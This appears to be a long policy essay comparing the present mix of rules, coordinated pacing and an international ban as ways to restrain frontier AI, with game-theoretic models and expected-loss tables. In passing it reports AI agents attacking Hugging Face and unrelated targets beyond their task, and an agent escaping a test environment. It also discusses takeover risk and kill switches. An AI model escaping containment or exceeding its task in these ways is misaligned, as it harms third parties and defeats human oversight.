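Courts are a doubtful last resort in a crisis. According to *Optimizing Constitutionalism*, judges who fear for the country's security often find "clear" authorization for a president's actions in vague laws. Vermeule and Eric Posner nevertheless deny that emergencies steadily erode civil liberties. In a passage Turley quotes, they say the best evidence shows no ratchet, meaning no lasting push in one direction. Turley points to the internment of Japanese Americans and the torture programme under President George W. Bush as abuses that political checks failed to prevent.

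Both sides may be right, since an abuse can be terrible and still end. But the lack of a ratchet in the United States is only limited reassurance about a world authority, because American emergencies took place in a country with regular elections, state governments and foreign rivals. A captured world authority might remove all three.

Requiring a supermajority for renewal also creates a risk of losing an institution that people still need, and that risk accumulates with each vote. Suppose an institution faces a vote every five years, and each vote has a 10 percent chance of failing for as long as the institution is needed. Its chance of surviving ten votes is about 35 percent. One remedy is to make a failed vote reduce the institution's powers without abolishing it, so that inspections continue even if it can no longer punish anyone.

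### The conflict between restraint and exit

A right to withdraw protects members if an institution is captured, but it also helps states that want to escape a sound one. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets members withdraw on three months' notice. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

The invented example shows how much leakage might be acceptable. Suppose a right of exit cuts the chance of capture from 20 to 10 percent, because officials know that members would leave. If the hazard is real, let *x* be the chance that a member leaves a sound institution and causes the catastrophe, which scores 0. With a 30 percent hazard and capture worth 30 points, the institution's value is:

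- without a right of exit: 76.8
- with a right of exit: 0.9 × (88.5 − 25.5*x*) + 0.1 × 30 = 82.65 − 22.95*x*

The right of exit is worth having if *x* is below about 25 percent, or below about 12 percent if the hazard is 60 percent likely. The right is therefore easier to justify while the danger is uncertain, and members can reasonably give up more of that right as the evidence of danger gets stronger.

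Staged powers follow this logic. An institution that restrains a dangerous technology could have three stages:

1. Members report their work and admit inspectors. Any member can leave at once.
2. Members also stop the most dangerous work. Leaving takes a year's notice, and inspections continue until the year is over.
3. The institution can also close facilities and punish a member that leaves to resume the work. The members can still dissolve it by a joint vote.

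Scientists from outside the institution would judge whether the evidence justified each increase in its powers. The powers would drop back a stage unless the scientists found every two years that the evidence still justified them. Members would therefore give up their freedom to leave only after seeing evidence of the danger and how officials had used weaker powers.

This eases the conflict but does not remove it. Good behaviour in the first stage is weak evidence about the third, because ambitious officials have reason to behave well until they have enough power. The states most in need of restraint can also foresee the third stage and leave during the second. If each of the first two stages lasts three years and gives no protection, a hazard with a 5 percent annual chance of striking has a 26 percent chance of doing so before the third begins. At 20 percent a year, the chance is 74 percent.

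Tewari cites a warning that making decisions in sequence creates an option only if people also have a credible right to stop, a limit on what they can lose, and a real decision to make later. In the third stage, the right to stop may no longer be credible, because an institution strong enough to keep a great power from leaving may also be strong enough to ignore a vote to dissolve it.

The members could keep their own armed forces and lend them to the institution for one operation at a time. This makes the final vote more credible, but a powerful member can refuse to help against itself or an ally. No design can make the institution strong enough to restrain every state and also guarantee that its members can end it. Founders have to decide whether they are more afraid of an institution that is too weak to restrain a state or one that its members can't end, and the choice can reasonably vary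 with the danger.

### Proposals built from tested forms

Some people hope to avoid part of this problem by reusing arrangements that already work. One example is Bostrom's open global investment model, in which companies with shareholders worldwide would develop AGI. Bostrom describes this as basically the status quo and says he does not hold the view with great conviction.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) instead takes Intelsat as its model. Governments created Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites, first under interim agreements and then, from 1973, under permanent ones. The proposed project would have nine founding members: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. All members would ban anyone outside the project from training the most advanced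 models.

| | Open global investment (single-company example) | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Who builds | A company with shareholders worldwide | Companies under contract to the project |
| Who can stop an unsafe system | The host government | The members, when they vote on deployment |
| Checks on the host country | Foreign shareholders, data centres abroad, promises not to nationalize | Shared kill switches, encrypted models split among the founders |
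| Right of exit | Investors can sell their shares | Countries outside can lose AI-related trade |
| End date | None | New arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that is sooner |

In Bostrom's model, a government regulates a company it does not own, so the approver is separate from the builder. Wide ownership also gives many powerful people a reason to oppose a seizure. Bostrom estimates that stock ownership has a Gini coefficient of about 0.90 to 0.92, on a scale where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means one person owns everything. A project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96.

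But shareholders may have very unequal control over the company. In Bostrom's illustration, some shares carry one vote, others 10 and others 1,000. If 1 percent of the shares were in the top class, 9 percent in the middle and 90 percent at the bottom, the holders of that 1 percent would have about 85 percent of the votes. Bostrom says the figures are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be widely spread. Laws that stop a government from seizing the company for bad reasons may also stop it from removing directors who abuse their power. In the version with a single company, governments could also hinder its competitors, so customers and workers would have fewer alternatives.

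Forethought's project has stronger formal checks. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough to decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or choosing the values it should follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. But the United States might be able to meet the first requirement by itself. Votes depend on equity, and companies and other members may buy 23 percent of it, but companies cannot vote. If companies bought all of that share and only the remaining equity counted, the United States would hold 67.5 percent of the votes, leaving the other founders' consent as the only real check.

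The kill switches are a safeguard well suited to an irreversible danger. If any of the nine founders could stop all the data centres alone, and each had a 1 percent chance a year of doing so needlessly, there would be about a 9 percent chance of a needless shutdown every year. A shutdown would be expensive, but the members could switch the machines back on, whereas they might never recover from a takeover that nobody could stop. The same reasoning supports requiring many countries' consent to release a model, since nobody can recall it once people have copied it.

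The project is weaker on separating roles and on timing. The same members would fund the systems, approve them and forbid everyone in the project from building rivals, so no member would be an independent builder or approver. The deadline for renegotiation, five years after AGI, could also come too late. The project is meant to go on to build superintelligence, and by the deadline the organization or a dominant member might no longer need the other members' consent. A deadline before the project starts training superintelligence would give those members more bargaining power.

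Intelsat's record is good evidence that governments can start with an interim agreement and replace it later. It is much weaker evidence that a dominant member would give up power, because controlling communications satellites never gave anyone a chance to rule the world.

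## Apply the steps to proposals for slowing AI

In the autumn of 2026, the heads of the two leading AI companies asked for rules that would slow their own work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face and other targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

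Governments have three broad options. They can keep the present mix of company policies and national rules, adopt coordinated pacing of the kind Amodei wants, or agree on an international ban on superintelligence.

### Who would hold which powers

| Option | Who holds which powers | What is new about it | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present mix | Companies decide what to train. Officials sometimes hold back a model, and auditors see what companies show them. | Very little | Companies can drop their promises at any time |
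| Coordinated pacing | Companies still build. An agency can block models and set waiting periods, and outside evaluators work inside each company. | A government sets the speed of research in private companies | Each waiting period runs out, but the agency's powers last until legislators repeal them |
| Prohibition | A coalition led by the United States and China tracks chips and stops dangerous research everywhere | States inspect one another's computing and research | Evidence that superintelligence would be safe, which nobody can yet specify |

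The US government already restrains some models. Fortune (2026) reports that export controls led Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a voluntary accord that President Trump and six AI companies signed on 29 September. The accord calls for each company to have technical controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it is not a law and names no common auditor or testing method.

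The companies have also restrained themselves. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment. Anthropic delayed its next model's pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model acquires its basic abilities) by at least six weeks, from November to January.

Amodei's September essay proposed three steps for coordinated pacing. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

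A second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), outlined an American law. Companies would have to assess the risks before each training run and before using a model internally, and a regulator could ban the release of a model that was too dangerous (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). The law would also make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones.

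On the day the second essay appeared, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, as a way to preserve human freedom (*People must remain in control of the future*). The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. But *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, which could do the checking if governments gave it the power.

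Employees of the companies have made a more modest request. In July, 1,224 of them signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", which *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces in full. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI research, but did not ask anyone to slow down now.

**Prohibition.** Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for a worldwide halt in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They suggest banning the publication of research on more powerful AI methods and making it illegal to own more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. States would have to be willing to destroy a data centre that broke the rules. Aaron Scher and co-authors drafted an agreement that year under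 which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track chips and prohibit dangerous research. Carlsmith describes their treaty as aimed purely at halting progress.

The plans differ over how long the halt should last and what should happen during it. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that today's researchers are clever enough to make superintelligence safe, so they would first use the time to raise human intelligence. Carlsmith expects most ways of doing this to take more than a decade. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a shorter pause. Its "Plan A" would have the United States and China stop the most advanced research for a couple of years, according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*.

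The group's plan is the only one of these with a clear answer to what should happen if the other side refuses a deal. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) recommends pausing research as soon as possible and trying very hard to reach a deal with China. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume research, but only as fast as they needed to stay ahead.

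### The baseline risk

Warnings became much more urgent in November 2026. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo, who now expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, and Paul Christiano, a member of OpenAI's board. Christiano saw "a reasonable chance" of a disaster within six months that would kill very large numbers of people or overthrow the government. thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* reports that he has called for a pause until alignment and security are in much better shape. The view that a disaster could come in the spring of 2027 is an outlying one even among the people who worry most about extreme risks, most of whom think such risks are more likely to be a few years away.

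The main new evidence came from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic removed the most important data from the published report because competitors could have used it, so outsiders have to take much of the conclusion on trust.

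This evidence is about the speed of AI progress. Faster progress raises *b*, the risk of carrying on, by leaving less time for safety research, but the evidence doesn't show by how much. Humanity could probably recover from a mass killing or the loss of the internet, so *b* should include only a fraction of the probability of such events.

The numerical estimates are older and vary widely. In late 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Their median probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Ord put the existential risk from AI this century at one in ten. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. As far as published results show, nobody has repeated the survey since the events of 2026, and the people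 giving the latest warnings mostly describe dates and scenarios instead of an overall probability.

Amodei objects to treating *b* as a fixed number. He thinks the risk depends on the choices of developers and governments, and that with the right choices it could be very small. That is a good reason to estimate the risk separately for each option, but it doesn't make the right choices likely under the present mix, where anyone who slows down loses ground to competitors. A range of 5 to 50 percent for the risk under the present mix covers most of the disagreement that could change the decision.

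### How much time the measures buy

The value of a restraint depends on how long it delays dangerous AI and what researchers do in the meantime. Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn far more from present models, and he believes an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. A late pause also does better than an early one in Bostrom's models of timing.

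The measures announced so far would postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than a year. The AI Futures Project estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay postpones them by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though its forecasters think this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic has postponed one large training run but continues other research, so most of its progress goes on.

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all office work |
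|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period, throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions, and Lifland calls the assumptions behind the second row generous. Waiting periods add more time than the training delay because they interrupt the use of each model to help build the next.

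Suppose safety research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year. A five-month delay then removes about 4 percent of the risk, and a delay of two and a half days removes less than 0.1 percent. If research removes 50 percent each year, the five-month delay removes about 25 percent and the shorter one about 0.5 percent. Amodei's extra two years would remove 19 percent at the slower rate and 75 percent at the faster one. Anyone who thinks safety research is slow should therefore find his proposed waiting period too short.

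The forecasters and Amodei disagree about this. He seems to think that the risk can become very small with little international coordination. They think making it that small would take many years, because they don't expect anyone to know in a year or two how to make superintelligence safe. In a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. American companies could use five months of that lead for safety work and still be ahead, but a five-year slowdown would outlast the lead, so it would need China's agreement.

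### Two countries that would both rather wait

People often describe this situation as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the American companies this way, since each wants a slowdown but none can risk slowing down alone. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race even though both would prefer to slow down together.

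Carlsmith argues that a race to superintelligence may be easier to stop than that. In his example, a country puts the chance of extinction at 50 percent if it builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if its rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. He leaves the other values open, so suppose the country gives 100 points to a world it leads, 50 to a world its rival leads, 75 to a world they share and 0 to extinction. If both rush, each is equally likely to finish first. The table shows the country's expected scores.

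| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Country holds back | 0.9 × 75 = 67.5 | 0.4 × 50 = 20 |
| Country rushes | 0.5 × 100 = 50 | (50 + 20) ÷ 2 = 35 |

If the rival rushes, the country should rush too, because 35 is more than 20. If the rival holds back, the country should too, because winning the race isn't worth an extra 40 points of extinction risk. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but only a hare alone. Each should go after the stag if he expects the other to.

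In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on how much it trusts the other. With these scores, the country should hold back if it thinks there is at least a 46 percent chance that its rival will too. Politicians who announce that the other side is bound to cheat can therefore bring about the race they predict. Even imperfect inspections help, since they only have to raise each side's confidence above the threshold.

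If slowing down reduced the risk only to 30 percent, the country would need to be 86 percent confident that its rival would also slow down. Rushing would be better whatever the rival did if the risk stayed above 33 percent, or if the country gave a shared world fewer than about 56 points.

A government that doubts the danger may also face a real prisoner's dilemma. If it puts the risk at 5 percent if anyone rushes, whoever wins, and 2 percent if nobody does, rushing alone scores 95 and mutual restraint 73.5. It would still slightly prefer mutual restraint to a race, which scores about 71, but it would break any agreement it could break safely. Carlsmith acknowledges this weakness in his argument. Some leaders may not believe in the risk at all, and may not want an agreement on any terms. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump rejected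 a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China called Amodei's plan a "Cold War playbook".

### A race that a greater danger does not stop

The finance scholar David Tan reached a bleaker conclusion in a model first published in December 2025. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players who are already racing and must decide when to deploy artificial general intelligence. The winner takes nearly everything, but a catastrophe would hit both players equally.

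A simplified version shows why the danger does not deter them. Let *V* be the winner's prize, *S* the loser's, *p* the probability of catastrophe and *D* its cost. Going first is worth *V* − *pD*, and going second is worth *S* − *pD*. The advantage of going first is therefore:

(*V* − *pD*) − (*S* − *pD*) = *V* − *S*

The cost of catastrophe has dropped out of the calculation, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. Each player may deploy even when *V* − *pD* is negative, because letting the other player go first would be worse. He calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region" and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse. A disaster short of extinction would not stop the race either, because the winner would still take everything.

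Tan's result and Carlsmith's depend on different assumptions about waiting. In Tan's model, a player who waits loses the race and still faces the same catastrophe. In Carlsmith's example, the risk falls from at least 50 percent to 10 percent if both sides wait. If mutual waiting reduces *p*, then *D* no longer cancels out, and a worse catastrophe strengthens the case for waiting. Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that is closer to Carlsmith's, in which restraint by both sides is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that their players choose before the race begins, while his are already racing and each assumes the other will speed up.

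Tan's assumption seems reasonable for two countries that can't inspect each other. It fits American companies less well, because one government can order all of them to slow down. OpenAI's pause in September, after an agent escaped, also suggests that an alarming incident can change what a company does, at least for a while.

Tan proposes making developers liable for catastrophes, and sharing the winner's prize so that coming second is less frightening. Liability alone looks weak against extinction, because nobody would be left to sue and no company could pay. Tan answers that a developer deciding whether to deploy doesn't know which kind of disaster might follow, so fear of liability for the smaller ones should make it more careful about all of them. But liability would not deter a leader who thought coming second was as bad as dying. Sharing the prize addresses that fear directly. Tan also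 thinks sharing would make inspections more useful, because inspections can slow the early stages of a race but leave each side afraid of a sudden sprint at the end.

### Failure, capture and safeguards

Each option could fail because of its details. Under the present mix, a company can satisfy the wording of a rule while ignoring its purpose. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote one safety document to comply with California's law on advanced AI and keeps a separate policy of its own. He fears that less careful companies would find such documents easy to game.

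The effect of a pacing rule depends largely on its definitions. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period exempts safety research, and the company decides which research counts. If a regulator set its limits by perplexity, developers would have a reason to build systems that are more capable in other ways but no better at predicting text. This problem with using a single score is foreseeable, but there may be others that nobody will notice until companies start designing models around the limit.

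A prohibition based on chips would weaken with time. If the computing power needed for a given performance keeps halving every eight months, then after four years a legal cluster of chips could do work that today requires a cluster 64 times as large. The limits would have to keep tightening, and each change would affect more ordinary users.

The danger of capture also grows from one option to the next. Under the present mix, the main risk is that one company or government gains a decisive lead. Under pacing, an agency that can block models could favour companies close to the president or punish critics. Amodei wants a well-defined procedure to prevent arbitrary and secret decisions. Lifland supports the power to block, but expects people to dispute the agency's judgements whatever the procedure, because nobody can yet measure the models' risks well. A prohibition carries the greatest danger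 of tyranny because it needs worldwide control of chips and research.

Pacing does well on one safeguard, the separation of approvers and builders, because the agency would own no AI. The proposal's weakest point at present is the evaluators' independence. Anthropic has promised six METR staff employee-like access, but the company can decide how much they see. thezvi reports that the access has fallen short of the promise because companies have trade secrets to protect. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, have legal powers that do not depend on the bank's goodwill. Evaluators would need similar powers, and someone other than the companies would have to appoint and pay them.

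The power to approve models is also of little use if officials do not understand what they are approving. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, warn that developers can now use AI to produce safety documents that look coherent without anyone understanding the system. They propose having each decision-maker state what they do and don't understand, then testing whether they can explain, predict and challenge the safety argument. They worked through two scenarios but have not yet tried the tests on real decision-makers.

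The prohibition drafts most need an end condition. A sunset clause would supply one, but if the ban lapsed, the states might start a race they had all secretly prepared for. Carlsmith's alternative is to attach conditions to each new level of capability, so that developers can proceed one step at a time and the restraint never has to end all at once. This would turn a prohibition into a strict international version of pacing.

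### A calculation with ranges

The comparison can use the expected losses from the break-even condition for tyranny. Let *r* be the share of *b* that an option removes and *t* the rise in the risk of permanent tyranny. As before, *w* is how bad tyranny is relative to extinction, and *c* covers all other costs, including delayed benefits and other dangers during the wait. Then:

expected loss = *b*(1 − *r*) + *wt* + *c*

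For the present mix, *r*, *t* and *c* are all 0. The middle values and most of the ranges below are invented. For example, a prohibition removes 60 percent of the risk on average if it removes 90 percent when it works and has a one in three chance of failing completely. The last two columns show which option has the smallest expected loss when one input takes its low or high value and the others keep their middle values.

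| Input | Low | Middle | High | Best option at low value | Best option at high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk under the present mix (*b*) | 5% | 20% | 50% | Present mix | Prohibition |
| Share removed by pacing | 10% | 30% | 50% | Prohibition | Pacing |
| Share removed by prohibition | 20% | 60% | 90% | Pacing | Prohibition |
| Rise in tyranny risk from pacing | 0 points | 1 | 3 | Pacing | Prohibition |
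| Rise in tyranny risk from prohibition | 1 point | 5 | 15 | Prohibition | Pacing |
| Other costs of pacing | 0.5 points | 1 | 1.5 | Pacing | Pacing |
| Other costs of prohibition | 1 point | 4 | 10 | Prohibition | Pacing |
| Badness of tyranny (*w*) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Prohibition | Pacing |

With every input at its middle value, the expected loss is 20 points for the present mix, 14 + 1 + 1 = 16 for pacing and 8 + 5 + 4 = 17 for prohibition. A small change in the inputs can reverse pacing's lead over prohibition. The present mix is best only if *b* is below about 7 percent, and prohibition is best if *b* is above about 23 percent, so estimates outside the range, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's, don't need a separate calculation.

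Pacing ranks first on the assumption that it removes 30 percent of the risk. It must remove at least 25 percent to beat prohibition and 10 percent to beat the present mix. A waiting period that added five months for safety research would just reach 25 percent if research removed half the risk each year, but only 4 percent if research removed a tenth each year. At the slower rate, pacing would have to add more than three years to remove 30 percent. The case for pacing therefore depends on either rapid safety research or much stronger measures than a 90-day wait.

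Whether prohibition comes out ahead depends most on whether it would work and whether people could end it. If the present race would create a 5-point risk of permanent tyranny and a prohibition would prevent it, the net rise in that risk is zero and prohibition wins, 12 points to 16. If a prohibition would last for decades and require officials to monitor researchers everywhere, the high value of 15 points may be closer to the truth, in which case prohibition loses badly.

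A more cautious rule judges each option by the worst combination of values in the ranges. With *w* at 1, the worst expected losses are 50 points for the present mix, 49.5 for pacing and 65 for prohibition. But if people could be sure that a prohibition would remove at least 60 percent of the risk, its worst loss would fall to 45 and prohibition would rank first. Evidence about whether inspections work is therefore valuable under both rules.

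The calculation assumes that each option is available, but campaigners also have to consider their chances of success. If *b* is 50 percent, a prohibition would save 21 points compared with the present mix, and pacing would save 13. Campaigning for a prohibition is better only if its chance of success is at least 62 percent as high as pacing's, assuming that a failed campaign for one does not help achieve the other.

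Preparing for a prohibition is easier to justify than adopting one now. Suppose better evidence will show that *b* is either 50 percent (with a probability of one in four) or 10 percent (three in four). If governments have the tools to enforce a prohibition by then, they can adopt one if *b* is 50 percent and choose pacing if it is 10 percent, for an average loss of 0.25 × 29 + 0.75 × 9 = 14 points. Without the tools, they would choose pacing in both cases and lose 16 points on average. If the evidence arrives before the catastrophe, the tools reduce the average loss by 2 points, so developing them is worthwhile if it adds less than 2 points of loss.

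This is a fair summary of what the employees' statement asks for. *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, takes a similar position and recommends steps that the United States would hardly regret if the danger turned out to be exaggerated. But a government could use the same tools to control AI for its own ends, so the safeguards have to come with them.

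### Objections and replies

**Nobody could verify a slowdown.** Inspectors can find large data centres, but secret research on better algorithms needs little space or equipment. Carlsmith notes that the Biological Weapons Convention had no effective means of verification, and that the Soviet Union ran a huge weapons programme for years despite it. Suppose each of five states has an independent 2 percent chance a year of secretly building superintelligence. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 26 percent over three years and 64 percent over ten.

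Supporters can reply that only a few companies make the equipment for producing the best chips, so states could verify at least a short period of restraint. Carlsmith also suggests that states could build their approved data centres where other states could easily attack them. Each side could then stop a rival that expelled the inspectors. This might discourage cheating, but it would also give both sides a reason to strike early in a crisis.

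Verification is a problem even inside one country. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post, observes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for the delayed training run or will see the new one. The post still accepts that something moved, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay in its share prospectus. Ordinary law makes it risky to lie to investors, so the prospectus gave outsiders better evidence than the announcement did.

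**Rivals would overtake us.** If democracies slow down and China does not, an authoritarian government could end up with the most powerful AI. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" partly for this reason. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he would combine pacing with limits on advanced chip sales to China and stronger protection against model theft. These measures could lengthen the American lead and give companies more time to spend on safety. But they also make it harder to persuade China that a slowdown is meant to protect everybody. A government that wants a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to slow down if the other does, has to convince its rival that it would not use the agreement to win the race.

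The objection is strong if one side restrains itself for a long time, but weak if the restraint is short. It is no reason to refuse an agreement that binds both sides and lets each check that the other is complying.

**The companies want rules that suit themselves.** Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asks why the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and about to go public when Amodei proposed slowing down. A leading company may gain if every company has to keep its present position, and large companies can afford expensive audits more easily than small ones.

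This is a good reason to distrust rules that the companies write or enforce, but it doesn't show that a slowdown is a bad idea, since a proposal can serve its author and still reduce the risk. Amodei accepts part of the criticism. In passages thezvi quotes, he writes that nobody should trust large technology companies to regulate themselves completely, and that obeying the new law should not protect companies from being sued. Legislators could test whether such statements are sincere by adopting the parts of a proposal that would burden the leading companies most, such as independent evaluators with legal powers and long waiting periods.

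**Treaties against dangerous technology only partly work.** The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, has a mixed record. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and only nine have them today. Alliances and the cost of a bomb probably explain part of the difference. South Africa gave up its bombs and joined the treaty. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, North Korea joined and left, and Iraq ran a secret programme while it was a member. The treaty also obliges its nuclear members to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, and they still keep thousands of warheads.

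Supporters of an AI treaty can fairly point out that far fewer states have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared, even though the Non-Proliferation Treaty has many faults. But humanity has survived with nine nuclear states because building a bomb does not by itself destroy the world. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, one unsafe superintelligence would be enough to do so, and an AI treaty with as many gaps as the nuclear one would only postpone the catastrophe. The delay would still be valuable if safety researchers used it well. If the danger is smaller, or depends on many developers cutting corners at once, a treaty with gaps could remove most of it.
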